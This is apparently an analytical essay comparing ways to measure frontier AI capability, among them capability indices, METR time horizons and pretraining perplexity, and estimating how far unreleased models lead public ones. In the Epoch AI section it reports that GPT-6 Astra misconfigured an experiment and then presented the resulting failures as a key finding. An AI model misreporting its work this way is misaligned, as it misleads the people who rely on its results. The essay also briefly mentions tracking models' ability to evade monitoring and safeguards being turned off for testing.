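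These small gaps between the top models are hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5 led the index in June with 162.5, but its 90% confidence interval ran from 159.3 to 165.8. That is twice as wide as the interval for o3, which came out 14 months earlier. If the October scores are about as uncertain, Astra's three-point lead over Fable 5.1 is weak evidence that Astra is better overall.

### What a single number hides

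The order of those two models also depends on the subject. Fable 5.1 solved about 14 more tasks than Astra on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, while Astra led by only two problems on FrontierMath Erdős. Someone choosing a model for software work could reasonably prefer Fable 5.1 despite its lower index score.

Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham that found a second dimension in nearly the same data. Burnham called it "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models at the time. The single number still predicts most scores fairly well, and on benchmarks with more than 40 results it explained 81% of the variation on average.

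Splitting the index by subject would show these differences but leave less data for each score. Epoch AI publishes a cybersecurity version, in which Opus 5.5 and Astra tie at 171, and warns that some of its scores come from only a few tests.

A model's score can also shift when nobody has retested it. In the example above, suppose contamination had raised Y's score on test A from 73% to 88%. Correcting this would lower Y from 2 to 1, test B from 3 to 2 and Z from 4 to 3. Z would drop even though its own result was sound. The gap between Y and Z would stay the same, because their scores on test B would still count.

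In practice the shifts seem to be small. Epoch AI has published two values for Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 and 153.1, a difference of less than a month of frontier progress. As a further check, Anthropic's internal capability index is within about two points of Epoch AI's for the seven older models whose figures oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists.

The index needs benchmarks on which the best models still fail some tasks, and adding more saturated ones hardly helps. Broken tasks distort the fit, because the basic curve assumes that scores can reach 100%. Ho and colleagues also point out that the choice of benchmarks affects the result. Their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

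### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. An AI agent's time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed with a given reliability. METR measures this with more than a hundred software tasks.

Skilled people first attempt the tasks, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write this curve is

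p = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success), and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and b = 1 would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would therefore be three hours, a quarter of the headline figure.

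The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. An agent might need only 20 minutes for a task that takes a person 12 hours. It might also fail a five-minute task of a kind that METR doesn't test.

### The latest estimates and the shortage of hard tasks

Episode 47 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. Ajeya Cotra of METR had expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. But in March, her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported that Opus 4.6, released less than three months after Opus 4.5, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

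The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its horizon could have been anywhere from 10% longer than the estimate for Opus 4.5 to nearly 14 times as long. This range doesn't include the uncertainty in the Opus 4.5 estimate.

Cotra explains that the suite was nearly saturated. It had far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and METR had more often estimated, rather than measured, how long the long tasks take humans. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the results show that its horizon is long but not the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The upper end of the interval then depends heavily on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

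Writing longer tasks is slow and expensive. Just measuring the human times for 50 new 32-hour tasks, with two specialists attempting each, would take 3,200 hours of work. By the time the tasks are ready, models may already be able to do many of them.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026. In the full title of their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new task suite includes more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than those in the original, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

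Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the frontier horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal takes these figures from The Information and gives no confidence interval. The figures fit the earlier estimate, since a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to roughly 45 hours by September at that rate.

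### Criticisms of the time horizon

Some critics question the human completion times used to calculate time horizons. METR's original analysis treats the average time of successful attempts as exact, although some tasks had few attempts and others had no successful ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include this uncertainty, and the confidence intervals widened by 14%. Counting failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

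The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. This makes sense because doubling the human time for every task would double every model's horizon without changing the growth rate. The trend would be wrong if the error in human times grew with task length, for instance because METR gave harder tasks to better people. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

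Another objection is that METR treats equal multiples of human time as equal steps in difficulty, which may not be correct. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses data on 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty rises with human time, rather than assuming the relationship. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, METR's assumption holds up fairly well, so the problem mainly affects comparisons with older models.

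The tasks also cover a narrow range of work. METR acknowledged this in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) and applied a similar method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use, though often with weaker data. The November update added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't mean that a model can do any week-long job.

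Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share METR's chart as a sign that models may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. It also quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The group could be right even if the chart is weak evidence about most jobs.

### Perplexity as a measure of capability

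In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Later training, much of it reinforcement learning, teaches it to reason through problems, write working code and follow instructions. Perplexity measures only how well the pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen.

If the model gives the correct next token a probability pᵢ at each of N positions, then

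loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A model that assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 to two correct tokens has a loss of 1.04 and a perplexity of 2.8. Its uncertainty is about the same as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower values of both measures are better.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that later training mostly harnesses intelligence that comes from pretraining. He therefore proposes using perplexity to compare developers and set shared safety standards. Developers would agree on perplexity limits and would not cross one until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

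OpenAI measures its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. On this code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68–0.70.

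METR fitted a trend to OpenAI's loss figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The shape of the curve could be partly a measurement artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers this possible but unlikely, and notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI's models split text into tokens in different ways.

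Unlike benchmarks, perplexity doesn't require anyone to write new questions or check an answer key, and it still shows small improvements when a model is already very good. Loss can only fall so far because some text is inherently unpredictable, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that perplexity has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete.

### Anthropic's reply

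Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The main limitation of loss as a measure is that it doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's capability index, as oaoage reports them, alongside scores from Epoch AI.

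| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest index score. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

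Kaplan's second objection is that developers could change the figure by choosing a different training recipe or test format. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their curves but not the values.

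Third, if a limit applied only to pretraining, developers would have an incentive to put more effort into reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes the post as saying that this "may be a more dangerous path".

In Ivanov's analysis of 19 open-weight reasoning models, newer models scored higher than older ones that predicted text equally well, by 6.9 index points a year. That is about half the rate of improvement at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35–75%), which suggests that a limit on loss would miss roughly that share of the gains. The result was similar for perplexity on code, web text and other material. It may not hold for the leading closed models, especially if a limit pushed developers to look for gains that don't depend on lowering loss.

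### Comparing the three measures

| | Capabilities index | Time horizon | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Good across generations, weak among the leaders | Good for software tasks, weak among the leaders | Poor when later training differs |
| Size of differences | Depends on the fitted curve | Has an intuitive unit, but very wide intervals | Precise, but not in units of ability |
| Timeliness | Needs results from several benchmarks | Needs new long tasks | Available right after pretraining |
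| Upper bound | None | None once hard tasks run out | None |

Claude Opus 4.6's score on Epoch AI's index is much more precise than its time-horizon estimate, even allowing for the intervals' different confidence levels. The time-horizon interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. The 90% interval on the index runs from 153.3 to 156.6, or less than three months of progress at 14 points a year.

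That precision applies only to a position on the index's own scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, where each extra degree means the same increase in heat. An index point or a doubling of the time horizon could represent a large gain in ability at one level and a small gain at another. This mostly doesn't affect claims about which model is better, but claims that progress is "exponential" or "slowing" depend on the scale.

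The index and the time horizon agree on the long-run trend. Ho and colleagues found that the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone. By their formula, a rise of 14 to 16.6 index points a year corresponds to a time horizon that grows roughly 9- to 13-fold a year, and METR's latest doubling time implies tenfold growth. The two measures are not fully independent, since developers train models for the kinds of tasks that both contain.

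Progress looks very different when measured by perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while Epoch AI's index rose by 27 points. Tracking loss alone would therefore have missed the rise of reasoning models. In 2026, loss began to fall seven times as fast. The best index score also rose faster, but the change was much smaller. It gained about 12 points in the year to December 2025 and 14 in the next ten months.

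The index can detect a change in pace fairly quickly, though not reliably. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, the method took two to three months to detect a doubling in the rate of progress, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which the rate had not changed. On real data, it dated an acceleration to April 2024. Epoch AI reports a smaller acceleration in the time horizon in October 2024, which makes a false alarm less likely.

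None of the three measures can show what the best models are unable to do. The index and the time horizon have the same limits as the tests they are built on, including weak harnesses and small budgets. A perplexity limit still allows large gains after pretraining, as the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows. Anthropic therefore proposes tracking general capability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

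## How far ahead of public scores are unreleased models?

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1. The preview scored 76%, or 88% with far more compute. OpenAI never released that version to the public, and the o3 it released the following April scored 53% at medium reasoning effort.

Disclosures since then suggest that unreleased models are usually about six weeks to four months ahead of public ones, or roughly 2 to 7 points on Epoch AI's index. On some benchmarks, at least one model was much further ahead. These estimates are based mostly on what companies chose to reveal.

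### Why o3 scored lower after its release

The table combines the December results with ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) and a later cost comparison by ARC Prize.

| Version of o3 | Tested | Score on ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview, high compute | December 2024 | 87.5% | — |
| Preview, low compute | December 2024 | 75.7% | $200 |
| Released, high effort | Later in 2025 | 60.8% | $0.50 |
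| Released, medium effort | April 2025 | 53% | — |
| Released, low effort | April 2025 | 41% | — |

Even the cheaper preview run cost 400 times as much per task as the released model at high effort. These are prices, so the difference in computing may have been smaller. But OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 does not offer the preview's level of computing.

The released o3 was also a different model from the preview. OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and it could read images, which the preview could not. According to OpenAI, the preview's training data included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, presumably meaning the public tasks. OpenAI didn't train the released model directly on ARC-AGI.

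The changes to less computing, different training data and product tuning all happened at once, so nobody can say how much of the drop from 75.7% to 60.8% came from each. With 100 test tasks, the drop is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is probably not just chance.

ARC Prize needed two attempts to get a usable score for the released model at high effort. In the first, in April, the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. That appeared to match the preview's score, but the tasks it finished first tended to be easier, and ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard. The model scored 60.8% in the later run.

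Launch scores can still come from a setup that customers don't get. OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's best score at any effort setting, and it ran some tests in its research environment rather than the product. It also turned off the production safeguards for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but the launched version refuses to write even proof-of-concept exploits. The score is therefore good evidence of where the frontier is, but not of what an ordinary user can do with Astra.

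### What outsiders learn, and when

Models that are still in training usually have no public scores. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, OpenAI revealed a model that it had been training since 28 August. OpenAI called it "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", which had come out only that month, and mentioned "unprecedented performance" on its benchmarks, but didn't give any scores.

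Finished models also spend time inside the company for testing and safety work. Acharya and Delaney say in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, published by AI Frontiers, that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months in internal use. Outsiders typically see the scores on release day. Independent testers sometimes have results earlier, but ARC Prize, for example, commits only to publishing them within 30 days after a model's release.

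Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review, according to hugobowne's summary of the system card. On 7 April, Anthropic published the card with a full set of benchmark results. Only selected partners could use the model, for defensive cybersecurity, so outsiders could not rerun the tests.

In June, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. It describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners. When a model is released this way, the public can test most of its abilities, but not the ones its developer is most concerned about.

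Some models are never meant for release. In August, Anthropic disclosed one, which it calls Model 2, in a risk report. Outsiders might not otherwise have known that it existed, though Anthropic's staff use it heavily for coding and other work. The company told Axios that it trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release" (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

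### Open problems solved by unreleased models

Since 2025, much of the public evidence about unreleased models has come from mathematics. A correct proof shows that a system can solve a particular problem, but not how far its model is ahead of public ones. Judging that also requires knowing how much computing the company used, how much experts helped, and how many other problems it tried without success.

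In the summer of 2025, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August but not the olympiad model, which Acharya and Delaney expected to stay unreleased for months. The result is easier to interpret than most because the olympiad's organisers chose the problems, so OpenAI could not select only those its model solved. However, OpenAI could have chosen not to disclose a bad result.

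In May 2026, another internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes* describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that worked without step-by-step human guidance. According to vzocca's *A Discovery by Accident?*, the model combined techniques that all existed already, and mathematicians later supplied a stronger form of one part of the argument.

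Four months later, anyone could use a model that solved open Erdős problems. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős for under $250 each. The problems differ too much for a precise comparison, but the result is consistent with a lag of a few months.

In August, Anthropic's Claude raised a bound concerning the Riemann zeta function from 41.6% to 67.2%. The model was unreleased, according to AInauten's *An unreleased Anthropic model made progress*. To check and explain the result, two Anthropic mathematicians validated the argument and two outside experts examined it. Claude also produced a proof that a computer can check.

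### 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's internal model proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This resolved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

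OpenAI set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. For Navier–Stokes, it asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and other groups to disprove it. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in roughly 50 hours. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new result.

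The researchers also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through, OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, which would cost $6.5 million at Astra's public price. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) priced the 300 billion tokens for all the problems at $15 million. FrontierMath Erdős allows $300 per problem, less than 1/20,000 of the Navier–Stokes figure. A model might solve a problem with the larger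 budget and score zero with the smaller one.

Nobody has reported giving Astra the same problem, budget and guidance. The Rundown AI points out that no controlled comparison supports OpenAI's "significantly more capable" claim. I expect the newer model would win such a comparison, but we can't tell by how much from the proof alone.

Two mathematicians had also come close to OpenAI's result with much less computing. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for almost a year. They used Claude and Codex, and ran Codex mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Willison dates their breakthrough to 15 August. They solved a version of the problem with no viscosity and an outside force acting on the fluid, and OpenAI acknowledges that they did so first. A rumour about their work had prompted OpenAI's effort. Experts using public models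 can therefore get close to an internal model's results, though Alpöge may also have had access to unreleased versions of Claude.

### The 3SUM proof

The best evidence of a strong model without a huge budget comes from Anthropic. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n numbers sum to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n², and computer scientists had built a theory on the hypothesis that no method could lower that exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered it to 1.9992. The same algorithm lowers the exponent for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995.

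An internal Anthropic model found the algorithm after an employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, whose security depends on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. It wrote 16 million tokens with no further human input.

| | Navier–Stokes | 3SUM and shortest paths |
|---|---|---|
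| Company | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Output tokens | 130 billion | 16 million |
| Cost of those tokens at Astra's price | $6.5 million | $800 |
| Human help in finding the result | Researchers moved agents and shared ideas between groups | None during the session |
| Other problems tried | All open Millennium problems and a few more | Other open problems in cryptography, number not given |

Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September under a confidentiality agreement. They simplified and strengthened it and found further consequences, but the core idea was already in the version they received. They had previously tried similar approaches without success, so it is unlikely that the problem was easy but neglected.

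Computing and expert help don't easily explain this, but luck in the choice of problem could have played a part. If a model has a 2% chance of solving each open problem and a company tries it on 50, the chance of at least one success is 64%, and outsiders may hear only about that success. OpenAI did name the other Millennium problems as targets, but it moved agents away from them too early for the failures to mean much.

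People can also get lucky results with public models, and far more people use those. If internal models were no better, I would expect fewer of the famous results to come from them. These results are therefore decent evidence that internal models are ahead, but they don't show by how much.

### How long is the lag?

Dates of internal use, disclosure and release give a better estimate. *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders for the AI safety group Redwood Research, provides the figures for GPT-4 and o1.

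| Model | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Early version, by November 2023 | Announcement, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| o3 | Preview scores, December 2024 | Release of a different version, April 2025 | About 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | Published scores, 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks |
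| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | Public release of Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| Model 2 | Internal use by mid-July 2026 | Disclosure, 14 August 2026 | At least 1 month |

The lags seem to have shortened, but they are measured from different starting points. GPT-4's seven months include the later training and safety testing that turned a text predictor into a product. The early version of o1 was presumably much weaker than the model OpenAI released. Mythos Preview's lag would also be longer if measured from the end of its pretraining.

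For Mythos Preview, the right end date depends on whether the question is when its scores became public or when people could use a model as capable. The system card made the scores public after six weeks, but people who wanted to use or test a model as capable had to wait for Fable 5, which scored about a point higher on SWE-bench Verified.

Buck and Anders asked how far into the future an outsider would have to see to know as much as an employee of a leading AI company. They guessed 2.5 months, similar to the median view of the AI company staff they had asked. The estimate covers all private information useful for safety, including training methods and how the company responds to problems. They consider advance knowledge of capabilities less important than knowledge of safety work, partly because companies now release models quickly. The writer is unusually well connected and hears rumours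 that most people don't, so the lag for an ordinary reader of public benchmarks is probably longer.

### From months to points

Epoch AI's estimates of frontier growth, given in the previous section, are 14 and 16.6 index points a year. Its comparison of open-weight and closed models suggests a faster rate for 2026. The best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones, which works out to 2 points a month, or 24 a year. The table applies all three rates to the lags above.

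| Lag | At 14 points a year | At 16.6 points a year | At 8 points per four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.6 points | 1.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 2.5 months | 2.9 points | 3.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 3.5 months | 4.1 points | 4.8 points | 7.0 points |

Unreleased models are thus typically about 3 to 5 points ahead of public scores, which is no more than the uncertainty about some public models. The 90% interval for Fable 5, for example, extended about 3 points either way.

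An increase of 4 index points would raise a model's score from 50% to about 70% on ARC-AGI-1, but only from 50% to 58% on WeirdML. A model that already scores 95% on ARC-AGI-1 would rise to about 98%, a difference that could easily go undetected on a test of 100 tasks. Even if companies published every internal score on the older benchmarks, an unreleased model's lead might not be visible in those scores.

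The lead seems larger when expressed in METR's time horizons. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a model that is 3.5 months ahead can complete tasks that are almost twice as long.

Averages also hide the jumps between models. Mythos Preview scored 13.1 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a gain that would have taken about a year at the benchmark's earlier pace of a point a month. This comparison calls for some caution because the published scores may come from a later version than the one staff began using in February, and very high scores on this benchmark partly reflect good guesses about faulty tests.

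On the index, the gap is smaller but still unusual. Opus 4.6 scores about 155 and Fable 5 scores 162.5, a difference of five to six months at the usual rates of progress. Mythos Preview was probably near Fable 5. Other companies' public models may have been ahead of Opus 4.6, which would make the lead over the public frontier shorter.

### What outside evaluators can see

Some outside evaluators get access to models before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that METR tested the models and that its findings were consistent with Anthropic's own assessment. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the published figures on testing time with help from Claude and found many models whose outside tests had no disclosed duration.

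Evaluators can also review a company's evidence instead of testing the model. METR did this for part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) and received an unpublished supplement. Even with access to the model, Anthropic had based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of its own tests of autonomy were saturated.

METR found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer in this survey as a "no". METR recommended a larger sample, more detailed answer options and other kinds of evidence. It also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up AI research before fully automating it.

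METR's review, published on 8 May, covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using a stronger model, Mythos Preview, for ten weeks.

Reporting schedules cause similar delays. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and its August report covered events only up to 15 July. A model that the company began using the day after such a cut-off might not appear in a risk report for four to seven months, though Anthropic could disclose it sooner in a system card.

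*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) discusses two laws that now cover internal use, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. According to Buck and Anders, SB 53 requires companies to report to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months on the risks from models they use internally. Mythos Preview went from internal use to public announcement in half that time, so state officials might have learned of it from the news before they received a report.

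These reports also go to the state rather than the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly focus on private disclosure. Officials may therefore learn more about the frontier while people who rely on published scores learn nothing new. Risk reports also need not include benchmark results that can be compared with those of public models.

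### A few months of ordinary progress, or more?

Competition is the main reason to expect a small gap. A company that withholds a much better model loses customers to its rivals. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year after its release in 2023, but that no model since has led for much more than three months. Buck and Anders doubt that a company facing this competition could still hold back a leading model for seven months.

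Model 2 also seems to fit this view. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it is only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the index, or about a month of progress. Anthropic says the step up from Mythos 5 to Model 2 was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

But the same report contains evidence of a larger gap. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. The older Mythos model outscored the newer one, so a difference of a few points may mean little, but Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is harder to dismiss. It also concerns the ability that would matter most for speeding up AI development. Mowshowitz suspects, plausibly, that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built it for internal work and didn't give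 it a full range of general skills.

Companies also have new reasons to hold models back. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its skill at cyberattacks, and Model 2 will not be released at all. If the most capable models are also the most dangerous, the best public models will fall further behind the best unreleased ones. Competition doesn't prevent this, because a company can sell a safer or cheaper model and use the stronger one for its own research.

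The gap could grow even if the lag stays the same. Progress is usually 14 to 16.6 points a year, so a three-month lag amounts to about 4 points. If AI doubled that pace, the same lag would amount to 7 to 8 points. Buck and Anders expect employees' information advantage to shrink in the near term. They think it could then become much larger if one company pulls ahead because its models speed up its own research. Such a company would feel less pressure to release its models.

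On the evidence so far, my best estimate is that unreleased models are a few months ahead of public scores in general ability, and further ahead in coding and research. This evidence is a weak basis for an upper limit because it comes from models that companies chose or had to disclose. The estimate could also become wrong without warning. If the leading company stopped releasing its best models, public scores would level off, and outsiders couldn't distinguish this from a slowdown in AI progress.

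## Do higher benchmark scores mean better real work?

When two models have very different benchmark scores, the higher-scoring one usually does better real work. Among the leading models, the ranking depends on the kind of work. Even the best models still produce some work that an employer would not accept.

### What benchmark tasks leave out

Most benchmarks set fairly narrow tasks, such as fixing a bug or solving a maths problem, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*. Benchmark makers do this because vague instructions make it unclear whether the model is to blame for a failure, and because every test run needs expert graders if no program can check the result. At work, people often have to find out what a client wants, collect material from several places and decide when the result is good enough.

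OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the GitHub issues used in SWE-bench were written by people for other people, often as part of a long exchange between contributors and maintainers. A model taking the test can't ask anyone to clarify an issue.

Model performance depends heavily on how tidy the task is. METR's original time-horizon study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found much lower performance on less structured, "messier" tasks. In March 2026, the forum post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively put the 50% time horizon for large software projects with easily checked results at between a month and several years. METR's estimate for the best model on its own tasks was then about 12 hours. The higher figure comes from demonstrations that put a lot of effort into elicitation. The post also notes that a large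 team of people who each knew little about the project could do many of these tasks, so the tasks' total length overstates their difficulty.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether models could do the work of its own staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports scores against the requirements a human employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means Epoch AI could safely hand the task to a model.

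Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. According to Epoch AI, each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each had one attempt per task and no human help.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. They did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A test that only checked whether the experiment ran would have missed this mistake. Despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

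Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models, again grading by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, a reason to distrust benchmarks that use models to grade this kind of task.

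These results fit poorly with OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards".

Fable 5.2's average of about 82% may sound close to automation, but a task usually has many requirements. Suppose it has 20, and a model meets each one independently with probability p. The chance that it meets all of them is

p²⁰

If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability p, it meets all 20 about 2% of the time at p = 0.82, 36% at p = 0.95 and 82% at p = 0.99. Real mistakes tend to cluster in the same tasks, so the true figures would differ. Still, average quality can improve for a long time before many tasks become fully acceptable, and the share of acceptable tasks could then rise quickly.

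Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a very small sample. A 17-point lead on 11 tasks is statistically significant only if the gap between the two models is fairly consistent, with a standard deviation across tasks of no more than about 25 points. Epoch AI's standards may also be stricter than other employers'. The test is good evidence that these models could not take over Epoch AI's work in November, but weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is the better model for office work in general.

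### Would maintainers accept the code?

SWE-bench counts a fix as correct if it passes the hidden tests. Maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves the rest of the software working. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much these additional criteria matter.

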